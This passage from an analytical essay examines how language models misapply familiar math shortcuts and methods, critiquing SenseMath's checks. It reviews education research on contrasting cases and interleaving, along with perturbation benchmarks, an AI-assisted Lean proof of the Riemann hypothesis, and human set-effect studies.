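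### Whether the checks were fair

Pairs most often failed the check that the shortcut worked on the strong problem. The paper's main example is 4,800 × 2,100, which GPT-4o-mini wrote for the category about estimating the size of a product. The model suggested rounding to 5,000 × 2,000 = 10,000,000. The exact product is 10,080,000, so the estimate is off by less than 1%.

The pair failed because the check accepts only rounding to a power of ten, such as 1,000 or 10,000. Zhuang and colleagues interpret the failure as a sign that models write numbers that look round but don't reduce to easy mental arithmetic. Yet 5,000 × 2,000 is easy to work out mentally, and they approve of rounding 248 × 4,012 to 250 × 4,000 when describing another category. Many teachers would use 4,800 × 2,100 as an estimation exercise.

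The check's result has some justification, because the paper defines this category as rounding to powers of ten. Both Qwen models' explanations mentioned powers of ten, so the instructions probably did too. If so, GPT-4o-mini didn't follow the instructions, but it still wrote a reasonable problem with a shortcut that works.

Other failures are harder to excuse. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the problem 8,500 × 9,600 and proposed rounding both numbers to 10,000, which gives an estimate more than a fifth too high. Qwen3-8B wrote 2,500 × 4,000, which is easy because 25 × 4 = 100, but its explanation was that both numbers are roughly 10,000. That would make the product 100 million instead of 10 million, and a pupil who trusted the explanation would learn something false.

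The checks were also too lenient in places. Qwen3-8B's control, 3,125 × 7,680, passed as a problem on which the shortcut fails, but multiplying the first number by 8 and dividing the second by 8 gives 25,000 × 960, which is 24,000,000. The program had tested only for the intended shortcut. The benchmark's own controls have the same weakness.

Some wrong answers passed too. The paper prints one pair from each model, and only Qwen3-30B's passed all six checks. Its strong problem, 10,200 × 9,800, works well because rounding both numbers to 10,000 gives an estimate within 0.05% of the exact product. For its control, 4,321 × 5,678, Qwen3-30B gave 24,537,538 instead of 24,534,638. Llama's control also passed the answer check with 64,120,000 as the product of 7,200 and 8,900, although the paper prints the correct value, 64,080,000, beside it. The program apparently accepted answers that were nearly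 right, but a pupil who multiplied correctly would get a different answer from the tutor's.

The range of 2% to 24% is a poor estimate of how often a teacher could use what these models wrote, because some rejected pairs were usable and at least one accepted pair had a wrong answer. A calculator could correct the answers, but finding numbers that show a pupil when a method works is harder to automate.

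### Why the contrast helps a learner

Educational psychologists use the term "contrasting cases" for examples chosen to differ in an informative way. In *Practicing Versus Inventing With Contrasting Cases*, Schwartz, Chase and colleagues (2011) compare them to wines tasted side by side, which helps a drinker notice qualities they would miss in a single glass. Near misses, which differ in only one respect, are especially useful. The problems 98 × 14 and 73 × 14 are near misses because only the first number changes. SenseMath's published pair, 98 × 34 and 47 × 40, would be less useful for teaching because both numbers change, and a pupil might not see which change matters.

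Much of the evidence for contrasting cases comes from outside arithmetic. In *A Time for Telling*, Schwartz and Bransford (1998) had some college students analyse contrasting sets of results from psychology experiments and then hear a lecture or read a text on the ideas behind them. About a week later, these students predicted the outcome of a new experiment more accurately than students who had summarised a text before the lecture or who had analysed the cases twice and heard no lecture. The contrasts prepared students for an explanation but did not replace it, so a tutor who uses them also needs to explain what the difference means.

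Schwartz and colleagues tested the timing of the explanation with 128 eighth graders studying density. One group learned the formula for density first and then practised it on drawings of clowns packed into buses of different sizes. The other group had to invent a measure of crowding from the same drawings before hearing the standard explanation. Both groups became equally good at using the formulas in word problems, but the group that invented a measure learned the underlying ratio better and more often recognised it in unrelated topics such as the stiffness of springs.

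That result separates carrying out a procedure from understanding a problem's structure in pupils, much as SenseMath is meant to do in models. It also means that good examples are not enough, because both groups had the same ones. If a tutor gives the formula first, pupils may not benefit from well-designed contrasting examples.

Comparing methods and comparing problems can both help. *Compared to what?* reports an experiment in which 162 seventh and eighth graders learned to solve equations by comparing worked examples. Some compared two methods for the same problem, some compared different types of problem solved by the same method, and some compared equivalent problems solved by the same method. Comparing methods improved conceptual knowledge and flexibility the most, and comparing types of problem helped less. A pupil learning the subtract-from-100 trick would therefore see 98 × 14 done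 both by the trick and by long multiplication, and would also see the trick used on 73 × 14.

### Practice at choosing a method

Pupils also need practice at choosing a method for themselves. *The Benefit of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Rohrer, Dedrick and Burgess, 2014) gives the example of a bug that flies 48 metres east and then 14 metres north. To find its distance from the start, a pupil must first realise that the problem requires Pythagoras' theorem, which the question doesn't mention, and then calculate the answer, 50 metres. If the problem comes at the end of a lesson on Pythagoras, the pupil can skip the first step. Most textbook exercises are arranged this way, which is called blocked practice. In interleaved practice, problems of different kinds are mixed, so the pupil has to choose a method each time.

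The closest human parallel to SenseMath's gap is an experiment in *The Effect of Interleaving Practice* (Taylor and Rohrer, 2010). Children practised four kinds of problem in either blocked or interleaved order, with the same spacing. Interleaving made them do worse during practice but doubled their scores on a test the next day. Most of the blocked group's errors on that test came from using the method for one of the other kinds of problem. When the experimenters then told the children which method to use, both groups scored close to full marks, so the blocked group could carry out the methods but had trouble choosing between them.

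Rohrer and colleagues tested the idea in ordinary classrooms in Florida. Over nine weeks, 140 seventh graders practised two kinds of problem in blocked order and two in interleaved order. On a surprise test two weeks later, they scored 72% on the interleaved material and 38% on the blocked material.

This large difference may not come only from pupils getting better at choosing a method. Interleaving also spread the practice over more weeks, and spacing alone improves memory. The four kinds of problem looked quite different, and when the researchers examined 756 wrong answers, only 33 showed signs of a method from another kind of problem. In 46% of the wrong answers, the pupil had chosen the right method but carried it out badly, and in about half, the researchers could not tell what the pupil had done. Rohrer and colleagues suggest that interleaving also strengthens the link between a kind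 of problem and its method, which would help even when pupils rarely confuse one kind with another.

Later trials have given very different estimates of how much interleaved practice helps. The Institute of Education Sciences' *An Efficacy Study of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* summarises one that Rohrer and three co-authors published in 2020, with 787 seventh graders in 54 classes. All the classes did the same practice problems, but in different orders. On a surprise test a month after the review assignment, the classes with mostly interleaved practice scored 61%, compared with 38% for the others. What Works Clearinghouse's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2020), a US government review of the trial, found that it met the reviewers' standards without reservations.

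But Matlen, in *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2026), reports a much smaller effect from a replication on a digital homework platform. Among 813 pupils in eight school districts, the interleaved group did 0.18 standard deviations better, compared with 0.83 in the 2020 trial, and the result fell just short of statistical significance. These results are preliminary and cover only two of three planned groups of pupils, but they are a reason not to assume that software that mixes problems will reproduce the gains of the Florida trials.

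In the study closest to SenseMath's subject matter, *Interleaved Learning in Elementary School Mathematics* (Nemeth, Werker and colleagues, 2019), 236 German third graders learned several ways to subtract, including two shortcuts, compensation and counting up. Compensation turns 547 − 399 into 547 − 400 + 1. Counting up suits 452 − 449 because the numbers are only 3 apart. Half of each class learned the methods one after another and practised deciding whether a given method suited a problem. The other half learned them mixed together and practised deciding which method suited each problem best.

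Nemeth and colleagues measured how well the children matched each method to problems:

adaptivity = *f* / (*f* + *n*) × 100%

Here *f* is the share of suitable problems on which a child used the method, and *n* is the same share for unsuitable problems. Five weeks after the lessons, the average for compensation was 56% in the interleaved group and 21% in the blocked group.

The interleaved lessons apparently improved judgement as well as inclination, though the group averages alone don't show this. A child who uses compensation on every problem scores 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%, and a child who never uses it scores 0, so the gap between the groups could come largely from more children using it at all, which is the inclination part of number sense. But when the researchers sorted children by how they used the method, they found three clusters whose average compensation scores were between 80% and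 89% a week after the lessons. Scores that high require using compensation far more on suitable problems than on others. Those clusters contained 80 of the 101 interleaved children in the analysis and only 32 of the 94 blocked children. The interleaved children also had explicit prompts to compare methods, so the mixing may not explain all of the improvement.

A tutor can interleave problems without writing new ones. Both Florida trials reordered existing problems, and a language model could do the same with those in a textbook. The failures in SenseMath's writing task matter more when a tutor has to write a problem on the spot, such as a near miss for the sum a pupil has just got wrong.

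### Right answers from wrong rules

A new problem is also useful when a pupil gets the answer right. Imran and Bulathwela studied 20,964 responses from pupils on the Eedi platform, each with an answer and a written explanation. Expert raters found 343 responses, about 2% of the total, in which the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed. Two of the 15 questions accounted for 71% of these.

One was (−8) − (−5), where the faulty rule about negatives described earlier gives the correct answer. The other was to find the missing number in A/10 = 9/15. Pupils can reach the answer, 6, by noticing that 9 − 3 = 6, without understanding proportion. By contrast, pupils almost never got 2*y* = 24 right by faulty reasoning, because no common mistake leads to 12.

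Both troublesome questions test procedures, but the fault lay in their particular numbers. When Imran and Bulathwela removed those two, the remaining procedural questions were no worse than the conceptual ones at exposing misconceptions. They cite the mathematics teacher Craig Barton's rule that a pupil who holds a key misconception should not be able to answer a diagnostic question correctly. To follow it, a question writer works out what each known mistake would give and changes the numbers if any mistake gives the right answer. With A/10 = 12/15, for example, the answer is 8, but subtracting 3 from 12 gives 9.

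A tutor could instead try to detect the flawed reasoning from the pupil's explanation. Google's Gemini 3 Flash caught 84% of 61 such cases and correctly passed 94% of responses that were right for good reasons, giving a discrimination score of 0.78. Llama-3.1-8B also caught 84%, but it wrongly faulted 45% of sound explanations, so its score was 0.39. Like the models that flagged shortcuts everywhere, it caught most real cases because it flagged too readily.

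Gemini misjudges only 6% of sound explanations, but flawed ones are so rare among correct answers that Imran and Bulathwela estimate it would raise about four false alarms for every real misconception it found. They suggest that a follow-up question may be more practical than a verdict. A pupil who has just solved (−8) − (−5) could try (−5) − (−8), where the faulty rule gives a wrong answer.

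## Using a familiar method on a problem that has changed

SenseMath tested only arithmetic, on five small or old models. If over-application occurred only in that setting, it would be a weak basis for a general warning about tutors. Researchers have also looked for it in algebra, probability and formal proof, often by taking a problem that models can solve and changing a detail so that the familiar method no longer works.

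### Small edits to competition problems

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) began with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a widely used collection from American high school competitions. Twelve PhD students wrote two variations of each problem. One has a harmless edit, usually a change of numbers, and can still be solved by the original method. The other has a method-breaking edit, which is about as small but makes the original method fail. It might raise the degree of a polynomial, destroy a symmetry, or make a number so large that trying every case is impractical. Both edits change the answer, so a model that repeats the original answer will be wrong.

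The table gives the percentage of problems that three of the 18 models got right.

| Model | Original | Harmless edit | Method-breaking edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

All 18 models did worse after the method-breaking edits. The score of OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model that reasons at length before answering, did not drop after the harmless edits but fell 16 points after the method-breaking ones. The score of Llama-3.1-8B, which SenseMath also tested, fell to little more than a quarter of its original value.

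In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, picked at random, give a presentation. What is the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to pick three people from ten. Ten of these give three consecutive seats, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the probability is 10/120, or 1/12.

In the changed version, the three people present in a specific order, and the question is how likely it is that the first presenter was sitting next to the second, and the second next to the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices of presenters. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the other two must be that person's neighbours, in either order. This gives 10 × 2 = 20 successful choices, so the probability is 20/720, or 1/36.

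Claude 3.5 Sonnet began one reply by stating that the order mattered, but then reduced the condition to three people sitting in a row and answered 1/12. It overlooked that the second presenter has to sit in the middle. Huang and colleagues gave the model the problem 20 times, and it answered correctly in half of the attempts. 30% of its mistakes came from treating the problem as the original one in this way.

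### How many errors came from the old problem

Over-application probably explains only part of the 16-point drop, because the annotators had to write problems that needed harder skills as well as a different method. Even a model that always chose the right method would probably have lost marks. To separate the two causes, researchers would need a set of equally hard problems that don't resemble anything familiar, which MATH-Perturb doesn't include.

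Huang and colleagues instead read some of the wrong solutions and estimated from 20 error cases that 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from memory of the original problem or its method. With eight errors out of 20, o1-mini's true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. If 40% held for all 60 method-breaking problems that o1-mini got wrong, memory of the original problem or its method would explain its errors on about 24 of the 279 problems, or 9%.

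Some of those errors were not over-application as defined here. One original problem asks for every integer *n* such that ⌊*n*²/4⌋ − ⌊*n*/2⌋² = 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. The changed version changes the denominators from 4 and 2 to 9 and 3, and asks only for the smallest *n*, which is 10. In five of 20 attempts, o1-mini correctly found that both 10 and 13 satisfy the new equation, but gave both as its answer, as if the problem still asked for every *n*.

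In another experiment, the researchers put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, much as a pupil might paste in a worked example from a textbook. This helped nearly all the models when the edit was harmless. When the edit broke the method, the example fixed 24% to 40% of the large commercial models' errors but also led them to fail problems they had solved without it, and most models' net gain was under 5%.

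Huang and colleagues expected this weakness to become the next bottleneck as models improved. Stronger models make fewer algebra mistakes and have fewer gaps in their knowledge, so a larger share of their remaining errors may come from using a familiar method where it no longer applies, even if the number of such errors falls.

### Edits that leave the method valid

Other researchers change only a problem's numbers or wording. The right method stays the same, so these tests don't directly measure a model's judgement of when a method applies. They show whether its ability to use the method depends on the problem looking familiar.

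*Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings* (Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Pennsylvania and Arizona State University, tested language models on 1,121 grade-school word problems and 268 problems from MATH. Each problem had several variants that differed only in their numbers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before answering, scored 97% on the original word problems and 73% on the variants. On the MATH problems, its score fell from nearly 100% to 72%. The other two reasoning models' scores fell by a similar amount or more.

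Those losses are probably overstated. The program that generated the variants' answers got about 8% wrong for the word problems and 17% wrong for MATH, so a model that solved every variant correctly would have scored only about 92% and 83%. Zhou and colleagues report that removing the faulty items made only a modest difference, but the errors in the MATH answers could account for about half of GPT-OSS-120B's loss on MATH. They also capped the reasoning models' replies at 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off some long solutions.

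Llama-3.1-8B was tested on both sets. Its score fell 32 points on the Pennsylvania group's MATH variants, but only 5 after the harmless edits in MATH-Perturb, where people had checked every answer. The results are only roughly comparable because the two sets contain different problems, but they suggest that changing the numbers alone reduces accuracy much less than the 32-point drop implies.

A change of numbers can also add a step. If 24 books go into boxes of 8, dividing gives 3 boxes. With 26 books, dividing gives 3.25, and the solver has to realise that this must be rounded up to 4. Zhou and colleagues found many errors of this type. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote its solutions as short programs, it lost 14 points on the word problems, and automatically rounding its answers recovered almost half of that. They also point out that in harder competition problems, new numbers often change which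 strategies are valid. The same thing happens when 73 replaces 98 in 98 × 14.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) argue in *Syntactic Blind Spots* that models also misapply familiar strategies when a simple problem has unfamiliar phrasing. In one of their examples, a dragon breathes fire to a distance of 1,000 feet. Polly can throw a javelin 400 feet, or three times as far when she holds a gemstone. How far outside the reach of the flames can she stand and still hit the dragon? The answer is 1,200 − 1,000 = 200 feet. A model gave 1,200 for the original wording, which puts the facts in long sentences with several clauses, and 200 for a plainer version.

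Williamson and colleagues tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had a language model rewrite each question a tested model had failed, using the grammatical pattern of a question the tested model had got right, and then asked the tested model again. On grade-school word problems, Qwen's accuracy rose from 85% to 89% and Granite's from 24% to 36%. These gains are hard to interpret because the researchers re-asked only the failed questions, so accuracy could not go down. Some answers might have changed on a second attempt with the same wording, and a rewrite can make the arithmetic more obvious as well as the grammar simpler. Even so, each model still failed more than two-thirds of the problems it had failed before, so unfamiliar phrasing explains at most a minority of those failures.

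Stronger models usually lose little accuracy when a problem is reworded. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), GPT-5 lost less than 1 point on reworded problems, while a model with under 2 billion parameters lost almost 10. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) distorted the text of problems from the AIME, an American competition, in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's general strength therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it handles a particular kind of change.

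### Evidence from 2026 models

*Reliable Use of Lemmas via Eligibility Reasoning and Section-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reran the MATH-Perturb problems on four small models. The best, DeepMath-1.5B, got 72% right when the edits left the original method working and 53% when they broke it, counting its most common answer from seven attempts. With only 1.5 billion parameters, it far exceeded GPT-4o's earlier score on the method-breaking problems, but it still did 19 points worse on them than on problems where the method worked.

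The main experiment by Xu and colleagues comes closer to testing whether a model can judge when a method applies. A lemma is a proved statement that mathematicians use as a step in a longer proof, and it usually has conditions. Xu and colleagues edited mathematical statements slightly so that a given lemma's conditions no longer held, then asked each model whether the conditions were met. Before any special training, the four models answered 24%, 48%, 72% and 89% of items correctly.

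The 89% score came from Llama-3.1-8B, which had rejected only 21% of controls in SenseMath. The higher figure may not reflect better judgment, because the conditions failed in every edited item and a model that always answered no would have scored 100%. On the ordinary test sets, where some lemmas were useful and others weren't, Llama scored between 52% and 75%. The same model can apparently look far too lenient or very strict depending on the form of the question.

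For larger models, the closest recent test uses riddles. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the second Friday to Monday, which removes the need for any trick. It has 30 such pairs of original and changed riddles. Here are the percentages of correct answers for three of the nine models.

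| Model | Real riddle | Altered riddle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99 | 30 |

On average, the nine models got 85% of the original riddles and 51% of the altered ones right, while 100 adults got 51% and 81%. When a model could recite more of a riddle from memory, it did better on the original and worse on the altered version, much as Huang and colleagues would have predicted.

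Two things limit what this implies for mathematics. Many of the altered questions still end with "How is that possible?", which encourages readers to look for a trick, although the human participants saw the same words and mostly didn't look for one. More importantly, the researchers collected every reply without extended reasoning and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. A model that could first think the problem through might notice the changed detail.

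More capable models are not necessarily better at handling a changed problem, at least outside mathematics. *MedEinst* (2026) tested medical diagnosis with cases that resemble a common illness but contain a detail pointing to another. It found no meaningful relation between a model's size and how well it avoided the familiar but wrong diagnosis, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made this mistake more often than some less capable models.

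Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result from advanced mathematics in *Can the Library Speak?*. They gave models a library of 82 proof methods, each with a description of when it applies. For every method, the model had to state which part of the problem the method would tackle, what it would do there and what conditions it needed. The procedure then ranked vague or unsupported proposals lower. In one illustration, a standard inequality between two kinds of average looks relevant, but it requires non-negative numbers and the problem doesn't state that they are, so the procedure ranks another method first.

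On problems from the Putnam, a hard competition for undergraduates, GPT-5.6 Luna's five highest-ranked methods included one from the reference solution 95% of the time. The top-ranked method from a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, matched the reference solution on only 62.5% of problems, rising to 72.5% when the model compared its leading candidates directly. Some of the methods that didn't match might also have worked. The experiment shows that a current model can reason usefully about where a method applies when instructed to spell out the conditions, whereas SenseMath asked for a verdict first and a reason afterwards.

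None of these experiments tests whether the models students were using in late 2026 can tell when a school method applies. No one appears to have published a rerun of SenseMath's applicability task or MATH-Perturb on those models. The claim that they still over-apply familiar methods rests on results from older models, smaller models and other subjects.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

By then the strongest models had gone far beyond school mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, and guided the approach until Claude got well ahead near the end, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which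 a computer checks every step. The next day, Lean's community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed the result with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Lean's checker accepts the use of a theorem only when the proof shows that each of the theorem's conditions holds, so the finished proof never uses a method where it is invalid. But the checker can't suggest good steps, and there are far too many possible steps to find a long proof by trying them blindly. The choices therefore had to be good, and near the end Claude made most of them. This makes it hard to argue that language models as a class cannot tell when a method applies.

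Without such a checker, models still misapply theorems in research mathematics. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes an audit of eight proofs written by language models. Each relied on at least one premise it hadn't established, and one used "a real theorem applied outside its hypotheses". In *Re²Math* (2026), models searching the literature for a theorem to complete a proof sometimes returned true statements whose assumptions didn't match the problem. These are the same kind of mistake as the boy's decimal rule, but in more advanced mathematics.

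The certified proof also leaves out the failed attempts. Claude may have tried many unsuitable methods before finding ones that worked. A checker makes such trial and error safe, but a pupil normally sees a chatbot's first reply.

A correct answer without a checked proof is weaker evidence about the model's choice of method. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) classed 8% to 44% of frontier models' correct answers to science and mathematics questions as "hacked", depending on the model. This meant that the model had guessed, searched or enumerated instead of giving a valid derivation. The rate rose with difficulty, from 2% on common problems to 28% on olympiad problems, so hacking may matter little for school exercises.

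Some of these classifications are debatable. In the leading mathematical example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated the sixth root, searched nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it bypasses the intended number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product proves that the answer is right.

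### From the strongest models to school products

A school product may run on a much weaker model than the one behind the Riemann proof. In a September 2026 rerun of the 100 questions in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 91 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a lighter model released the same week, scored 41. *MathNet* (2026) reports a similar gap on harder mathematics problems, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76% and a group that included GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored roughly 40%.

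A tutor's accuracy depends on its model's settings as well as on which model it uses. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 98% of a set of multiplications right with maximal reasoning and 14% with minimal reasoning. More reasoning costs more and makes the user wait longer, so the maker of a tutor for thousands of pupils has some incentive to limit it.

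These gaps may be smaller on ordinary schoolwork. GPT-5 Codex got full marks on a Korean college entrance exam that it could not have seen in training, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025), and lighter models have improved since. Most current models will probably give a pupil the right answer to a textbook problem. But exam marks don't show whether a model judges shortcuts any better than GPT-4.1-mini did in SenseMath.

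A proof checker wouldn't help judge whether a shortcut is worth using. Lean would accept 1,400 − 27 × 14 as a rewriting of 73 × 14, because it checks whether a step is valid, not whether it saves any work. Proving a theorem also doesn't require explaining to a ten-year-old why rounding up to 100 and subtracting the extra works well for 98 but isn't worth doing for 73. A model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may well be able to give that explanation, but the proof doesn't test whether it can.

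## Whether misjudging a method shows a lack of understanding

Premise 2 of the argument for caution attributes the models' misjudgements to a lack of structural understanding. Zhuang and colleagues infer this from behaviour alone, and their reasoning runs roughly like this:

- Whoever understands a method can tell which problems it suits.
- The model cannot tell which problems the shortcut suits.
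- Therefore, the model does not understand the shortcut.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and both are plausible. Skemp held that a pupil who knows why a rule works can work out where it works. The philosopher James Woodward ties understanding to the ability to answer "what if things had been different?" questions. One such question is what happens to the 98 × 14 shortcut when 98 becomes 73. The five models in SenseMath accepted most problems as suitable for the intended shortcut, whether or not it fitted. But people who understand a method also misapply it, and a model may have knowledge that it doesn't show when answering a particular question.

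### People who understand also over-apply

The psychologist Abraham Luchins published the classic demonstration in 1942. Participants had to measure out a given amount of water using three jars of known sizes. The first six problems needed the same long method of filling jar B, then pouring off enough to fill jar A once and jar C twice. If jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, that gives 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100.

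The next two problems could be solved by either the long method or a much shorter one. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the long method works, but so does 23 − 3. The ninth problem could be solved only by the short method. *Mind the Trap*, a later study of mindfulness, has a version with jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a target of 6, where the long method gives 9 and 14 − 8 gives 6. Both methods worked on the two problems after that.

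*On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) reports that a group of college freshmen tested by Luchins used the long method in 77% of their solutions to the first two problems that allowed a choice of method. After the ninth problem, they still used it more than 60% of the time. Luchins also tested schoolchildren under heavy time pressure, and only 3 of 98 solved the ninth problem, compared with 42% of children in calmer conditions.

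Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, varied the amount of practice by giving 81 undergraduates between 0 and 40 problems that needed the long method, followed by the same kinds of test problem. The table shows what percentage of students used the short method on both of the first two problems that allowed it, and what percentage solved the problem that required it.

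| Practice problems | Used short method when optional | Solved problem that required it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 95 |
| 1 | 22 | 89 |
| 5 | 27 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 12 | 75 |
| 40 | 7 | 43 |

The groups that practised averaged only 12 people, so the individual percentages are rough. With more practice, students got worse at judging when the long method applied, but they also got faster at carrying it out. Those with the most practice were the fastest, taking 18 seconds over their last practice problem, compared with 32 seconds for those who did just one.

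Nobody would conclude that an undergraduate who overlooks the solution 14 − 8 = 6 doesn't understand subtraction. The habit of over-applying a method also doesn't require any understanding. Shulman forced ten rats to take a zigzag route through a maze about fifty times, and they tended to keep taking it after a short route was open again. Over-application on its own is therefore weak evidence about understanding.

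Shulman also pointed out that someone who has practised the long method can finish a jar problem in seconds and might spend longer looking for a better way. Sticking with the habit is therefore fairly sensible on the problems that allow both methods, and only the ninth problem shows a clear failure.

The comparison with SenseMath is imperfect, though. Luchins's participants had just solved six problems the same way and weren't asked whether the method still suited the next one, whereas the models were asked directly whether a quick way existed. When Luchins had participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers, more than half used the short method on the remaining problems, although Shulman describes later attempts to weaken the habit, including one with real jars and water, as not very successful. A more defensible premise would be that someone who understands a method can *usually* tell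 where it applies when asked to think about it, so failing such a test would be evidence, but not proof, of a gap in understanding.

Zhuang and colleagues draw a parallel with people, writing that human procedural fluency develops ahead of conceptual understanding. They cite *Developing conceptual understanding and procedural skill in mathematics* (Rittle-Johnson, Siegler and Alibali, 2001), but that study of children learning about decimals found that the two grew together. Children who started with more conceptual knowledge gained more procedural skill, and gains in skill then predicted gains in conceptual knowledge.

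A child whose skill is ahead of her judgement may be partway through learning, and more practice may help her judgement catch up. A language model doesn't usually change its parameters as it talks to pupils, so its judgement won't necessarily improve in the same way.

### Knowledge that a question fails to bring out

The claim that models can't tell when a shortcut applies rests largely on their answers to one loosely worded yes-or-no question. Even experts can do badly on a question despite having the ability it tests.

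In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet describe an experiment in which strong chess players had to find the shortest checkmate in a position. The position had a famous five-move checkmate and a less familiar one that took only three moves. Half of the International Masters found the shorter one, as did 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, the lowest of the three ranks. The researchers then moved one piece so that the famous checkmate no longer worked. All the players who had missed the three-move checkmate now found it, so they had been capable of finding it before.

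Language models need a similar test that removes possible obstacles without changing the knowledge required. For SenseMath's applicability task, researchers could ask which of two problems suits a shortcut better, name the shortcut, and let the model work on the problems before it answers. If a model still failed after all three changes, across many problems and wordings, a lack of understanding would be the best explanation. If it succeeded, the original failure would mostly be due to how the researchers had asked the question.

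Extended reasoning can greatly improve a model's judgments. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) tested whether models made better final choices as they received more evidence. With extended reasoning, all eight configurations did, by an average of 40 percentage points. Without it, only GPT-4.1-mini met the same standard, and the average gain was 37 points smaller. Prompting models to reason step by step helped much less than extended reasoning. The task involved probability, not shortcuts, but it shows that a quick verdict can be very misleading. Extended reasoning is not always enough, however, since o1-mini still misapplied old methods to some of the altered problems in MATH-Perturb.

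A better prompt can also reveal too much. If a researcher asks, "Is 73 close enough to 100 for subtracting from 100 to save work?", the researcher has already identified the feature that matters. A correct answer shows that the model can check a condition, but not that it would check it without being prompted. The fairest prompt would use the same general wording for every problem and leave the model to find the relevant feature.

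### Models that define a concept but misuse it

The strongest case for a real gap in understanding comes from work on concepts outside arithmetic. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining why exams work for people. An exam can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept, but people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways, and a good exam catches those misunderstandings. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

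They express this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that gives 1 to every statement or example it treats as valid and 0 to the rest, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions *S* with this property:

if a human interpretation *f* agrees with *f*\* on everything in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly therefore understands the concept. But a model might misunderstand the concept in ways that no person does, so it could answer them all correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend. In their leading example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its own words didn't rhyme.

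"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, treating a correct definition as the initial sign of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of tasks that involved writing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. When they had to decide whether something was an example, about 28% of their answers were wrong, which is a "potemkin rate" of 0.55 on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

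In another test, each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, and the researchers later asked the same model which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2% of the time. These contradictions are harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding between the model and the examiner, because an unusual but consistent idea of the concept wouldn't explain them.

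A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, makes several objections, the most important being that people also memorise definitions they can't apply. The pupils in Skemp's story about the area of a field are an example. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to people, so nobody knows how often people would fail in this way. The researchers reply that some of the models' mistakes are ones no person who understood the concept would make. The post's author guesses that people would do better than the models and accepts the results as some evidence of a weakness in the models.

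The paper doubled only the classification error rates in its main experiment, so the 40% failure rates for writing and editing should not be halved. The post also objects that doubling the error rates makes them look worse, and it halves all of them.

The labels for the psychology concepts are also open to dispute. Behavioural scientists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether a post shows a particular bias. A model whose answer differs from the label hasn't necessarily misunderstood the concept. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and no one appears to have published a rerun on the models of late 2026.

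Extended reasoning did not reliably reduce these failures even in those older models. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, did better than DeepSeek-V3 at classifying examples, about the same at writing them and worse at editing them. This makes it harder to attribute all the failures to too little reasoning before answering.

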